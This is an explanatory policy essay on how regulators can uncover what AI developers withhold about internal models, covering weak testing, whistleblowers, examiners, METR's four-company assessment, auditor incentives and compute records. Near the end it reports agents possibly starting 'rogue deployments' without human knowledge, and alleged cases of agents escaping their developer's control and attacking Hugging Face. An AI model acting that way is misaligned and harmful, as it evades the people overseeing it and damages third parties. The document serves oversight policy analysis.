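A company could understate a model's capabilities by testing it weakly. Suppose an internal model solves 40% of a set of engineering tasks in one attempt with basic tools, and 70% with the tools and extra attempts the company's engineers normally give it. Both figures are true, but a regulator who sees only the lower one will underestimate the model. A rule could require companies to test a model in the form their staff use, and to let outsiders repeat the test.

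A company could also label operational use as research. Kwon and Casper suggest basing reporting duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, but the regulator would still depend on the company's description. They also consider a threshold for the total computing power used to run a model. This is easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless model that thousands of employees use to draft emails and miss a dangerous one that a small team uses sparingly.

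Splitting a large change into small ones is easier to prevent. If a company has to report any rise of 10 percentage points in the share of its work done autonomously, it could raise the share by four points a month and never have to file. The rule should compare each new figure with the last one the company reported. The third four-point rise would then bring the total to 12 points and require a filing.

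The simplest way for a company to withhold information from a regulator is to send conclusions without the data behind them. Both state laws ask for summaries of risk assessments, and Kwon and Casper find that neither gives the regulator a way to verify them. SB 53 requires companies to keep redacted text for five years, but that rule does not cover the test results behind a confidential summary. ARI would require companies to keep internal records that examiners could inspect, and would penalise companies that failed to keep them.

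Vague wording in a company's safety framework can make a violation hard to prove, even when the model is public. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this and said the relevant language in its safety framework was ambiguous. The state would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The watchdog could at least read a safety report on the model, which might not have been available if OpenAI had kept the model in-house.

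Regulators therefore need several ways to detect what a report omits. If five independent checks each had a 10% chance of exposing a hidden capability, together they would expose it about 41% of the time. That would make the largest EU fine in the table an effective deterrent. In practice the combined chance would be lower, because most of the checks depend on the company's own records and would overlap.

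### Whistleblowers

Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations involving internal models. For example, an employee may know that a model the company calls experimental is writing most of its training code.

However, speaking out can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower law would have helped little, because it protects people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks that worried AI employees didn't involve any.

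SB 53 goes further by protecting certain employees who report a concern even if their company has broken no law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation.

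The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who works on training efficiency probably doesn't qualify, but might be the first to notice that AI had doubled the pace of research. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only when they report a suspected violation.

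The special protection also covers reports to the attorney general or a federal authority, but not reports to Cal OES, the agency that receives the summaries. Someone who told Cal OES that a summary was false would have to rely on the general law. New York's RAISE Act had no equivalent protections when Kwon and Casper analysed it, before its final amendment. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

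A reward could offset some of the whistleblower's risk. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Small fines therefore weaken deterrence both directly and by leaving little money to reward people who expose violations.

Whistleblowers are best at revealing a specific secret or a false statement. They are less useful for tracking gradual change, which may not look like wrongdoing to anyone involved. A company can also limit knowledge of a project to a few trusted people, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

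### Examiners inside the company

ARI proposes that the government keep a dedicated team to oversee AI developers' safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest US banks. Other government teams would test the models. ARI wants both because a test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, while an examiner can discover that the company never ran the test.

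Regulators cannot ask about a model they do not know exists. Permanent examiners would also help with this problem, because they would regularly talk to engineers and read internal documents. They could learn about a model nobody had reported, and could notice a company starting to depend on it between quarterly filings.

Regulators may not act on a problem even after they find it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found. Examiners of AI companies could make the same mistakes, especially if they depended on a company's engineers to explain what they were looking at.

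Examiners might also come to share the company's point of view or hope to work there. ARI would rotate the teams and restrict staff from moving between them and the companies they examine. But restricting examiners' future jobs makes recruitment harder, and *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that people who can test frontier models properly are scarce and increasingly work for private companies.

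### METR's examination of four companies

METR has shown that outsiders can examine models that only a company's staff can use. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

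METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly resistant to shutdown. The exercise also produced some evidence about private returns. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents did significant engineering work at the companies and could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks.

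METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could publish. The companies could not veto the public report. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It assured readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to those conclusions.

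This is good evidence that a company can open its internal models to outsiders without publishing its secrets, but weaker evidence about what an unwilling company would reveal. Any participant could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so readers cannot tell whether others did. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, in part because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

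METR also says that AI companies have given it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This support may give METR a reason to avoid conflict with those companies, even though it had editorial control.

A mandatory version of the assessment could keep the same access but let a regulator, rather than the company, decide which trade secrecy claims justify a redaction. It could also prevent companies from withdrawing quietly. The assessment could be repeated at fixed intervals, which METR considers more promising than examining a single model at release.

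### Auditors and who pays them

Private auditors could examine more companies than a small government agency. An auditor can check the figures in a filing against the company's records, repeat some of the company's tests and criticise its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its reasoning. METR published its original review and an updated one, explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

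Auditors can evaluate only what they are shown, and the Council on Foreign Relations article points out that outside evaluators now get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The article compares evaluators paid by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. The White House task force's year-end deadline for hiring external auditors carries the same risk, because a developer that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one.

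In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had independent teams repeat the measurements. They found that under the existing system about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, and that many auditors reported numbers just below it.

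To change the auditors' incentives at some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

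ARI's proposal has several of the same features. Developers would pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and the government would eventually assign one of the two auditors in each area of risk. Government examiners would repeat some of the auditors' work, much as the researchers rechecked emissions. The Gujarat results are a good reason to prefer this arrangement to letting developers hire whichever auditors they like.

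The researchers in Gujarat could catch a false reading because they had an accepted way to measure smoke, but there is no equally reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is or how much it speeds up research. Two honest auditors could reach different answers, which would make a dishonest one harder to identify. The comparison with Gujarat applies best to figures that someone can count again, such as computing use or the number of code changes that people reviewed.

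### Computing and energy records

Regulators could check some of those figures against records held outside the company. Cloud providers know how many chips a developer rents, and electricity suppliers know how much power its data centres use. Tax reporting shows why such records matter. The US tax authority estimates that people fail to report about 1% of income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports.

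Suppose a developer's data centres draw 140 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. The data centres could then run 100,000 chips at full power. If the developer's records account for only 80,000, an examiner should ask about the other 20,000. The company would have to explain the gap, which may have an innocent cause, such as older equipment that uses more electricity.

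Power readings cannot distinguish training from serving customers or internal use. An examiner needs the developer's own logs, which record the jobs that ran on each chip, to tell these uses apart. Customer bills can help check the logs, because a company that says it used half its chips to serve customers should have sales to match.

Even complete logs would not show how capable a model is. They might show that 15% of a company's chips ran AI for its staff, but someone would have to look at a sample of the jobs to learn whether the AI was writing advertisements or designing the next model. Computing records are also much less useful for detecting a valuable hidden idea than a large hidden project. For example, a company that found a way to train models at half the cost and spent the savings on more training would use as much electricity as before.

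### Protection for telling the truth

Regulators can also encourage honest reporting by reducing what a company gains from hiding a capability. If secrecy protects a lead worth $300 million and an honest report would lead to restrictions costing $200 million, hiding the capability gains the company $500 million. ARI's proposal would reduce that gain by barring penalties for truthful disclosures. It would also protect developers that correct their own mistakes in good faith, but knowingly false statements would still bring penalties.

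This protection can only partly shield a company from the consequences of reporting honestly, because a regulator that learns of a dangerous model has to be free to restrict it. Complete immunity would be worse, because a company could confess to a violation and then continue it. A more balanced rule would reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reported its own violation and increase it for one whose violation came out some other way.

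OpenAI's dispute with California shows how hard it is to encourage candour once an investigation has begun. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California attorney general alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI made this admission to the attorney general's office, which then used it in a public lawsuit, so other companies may conclude that they should admit as little as possible. But the attorney general also accuses OpenAI of withholding details and answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the office.

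Companies also fail to report incidents they have not noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A larger fine or a promise of leniency would not have produced an earlier report. A regulator that relies on companies to report incidents therefore has to check whether their monitoring would detect them.
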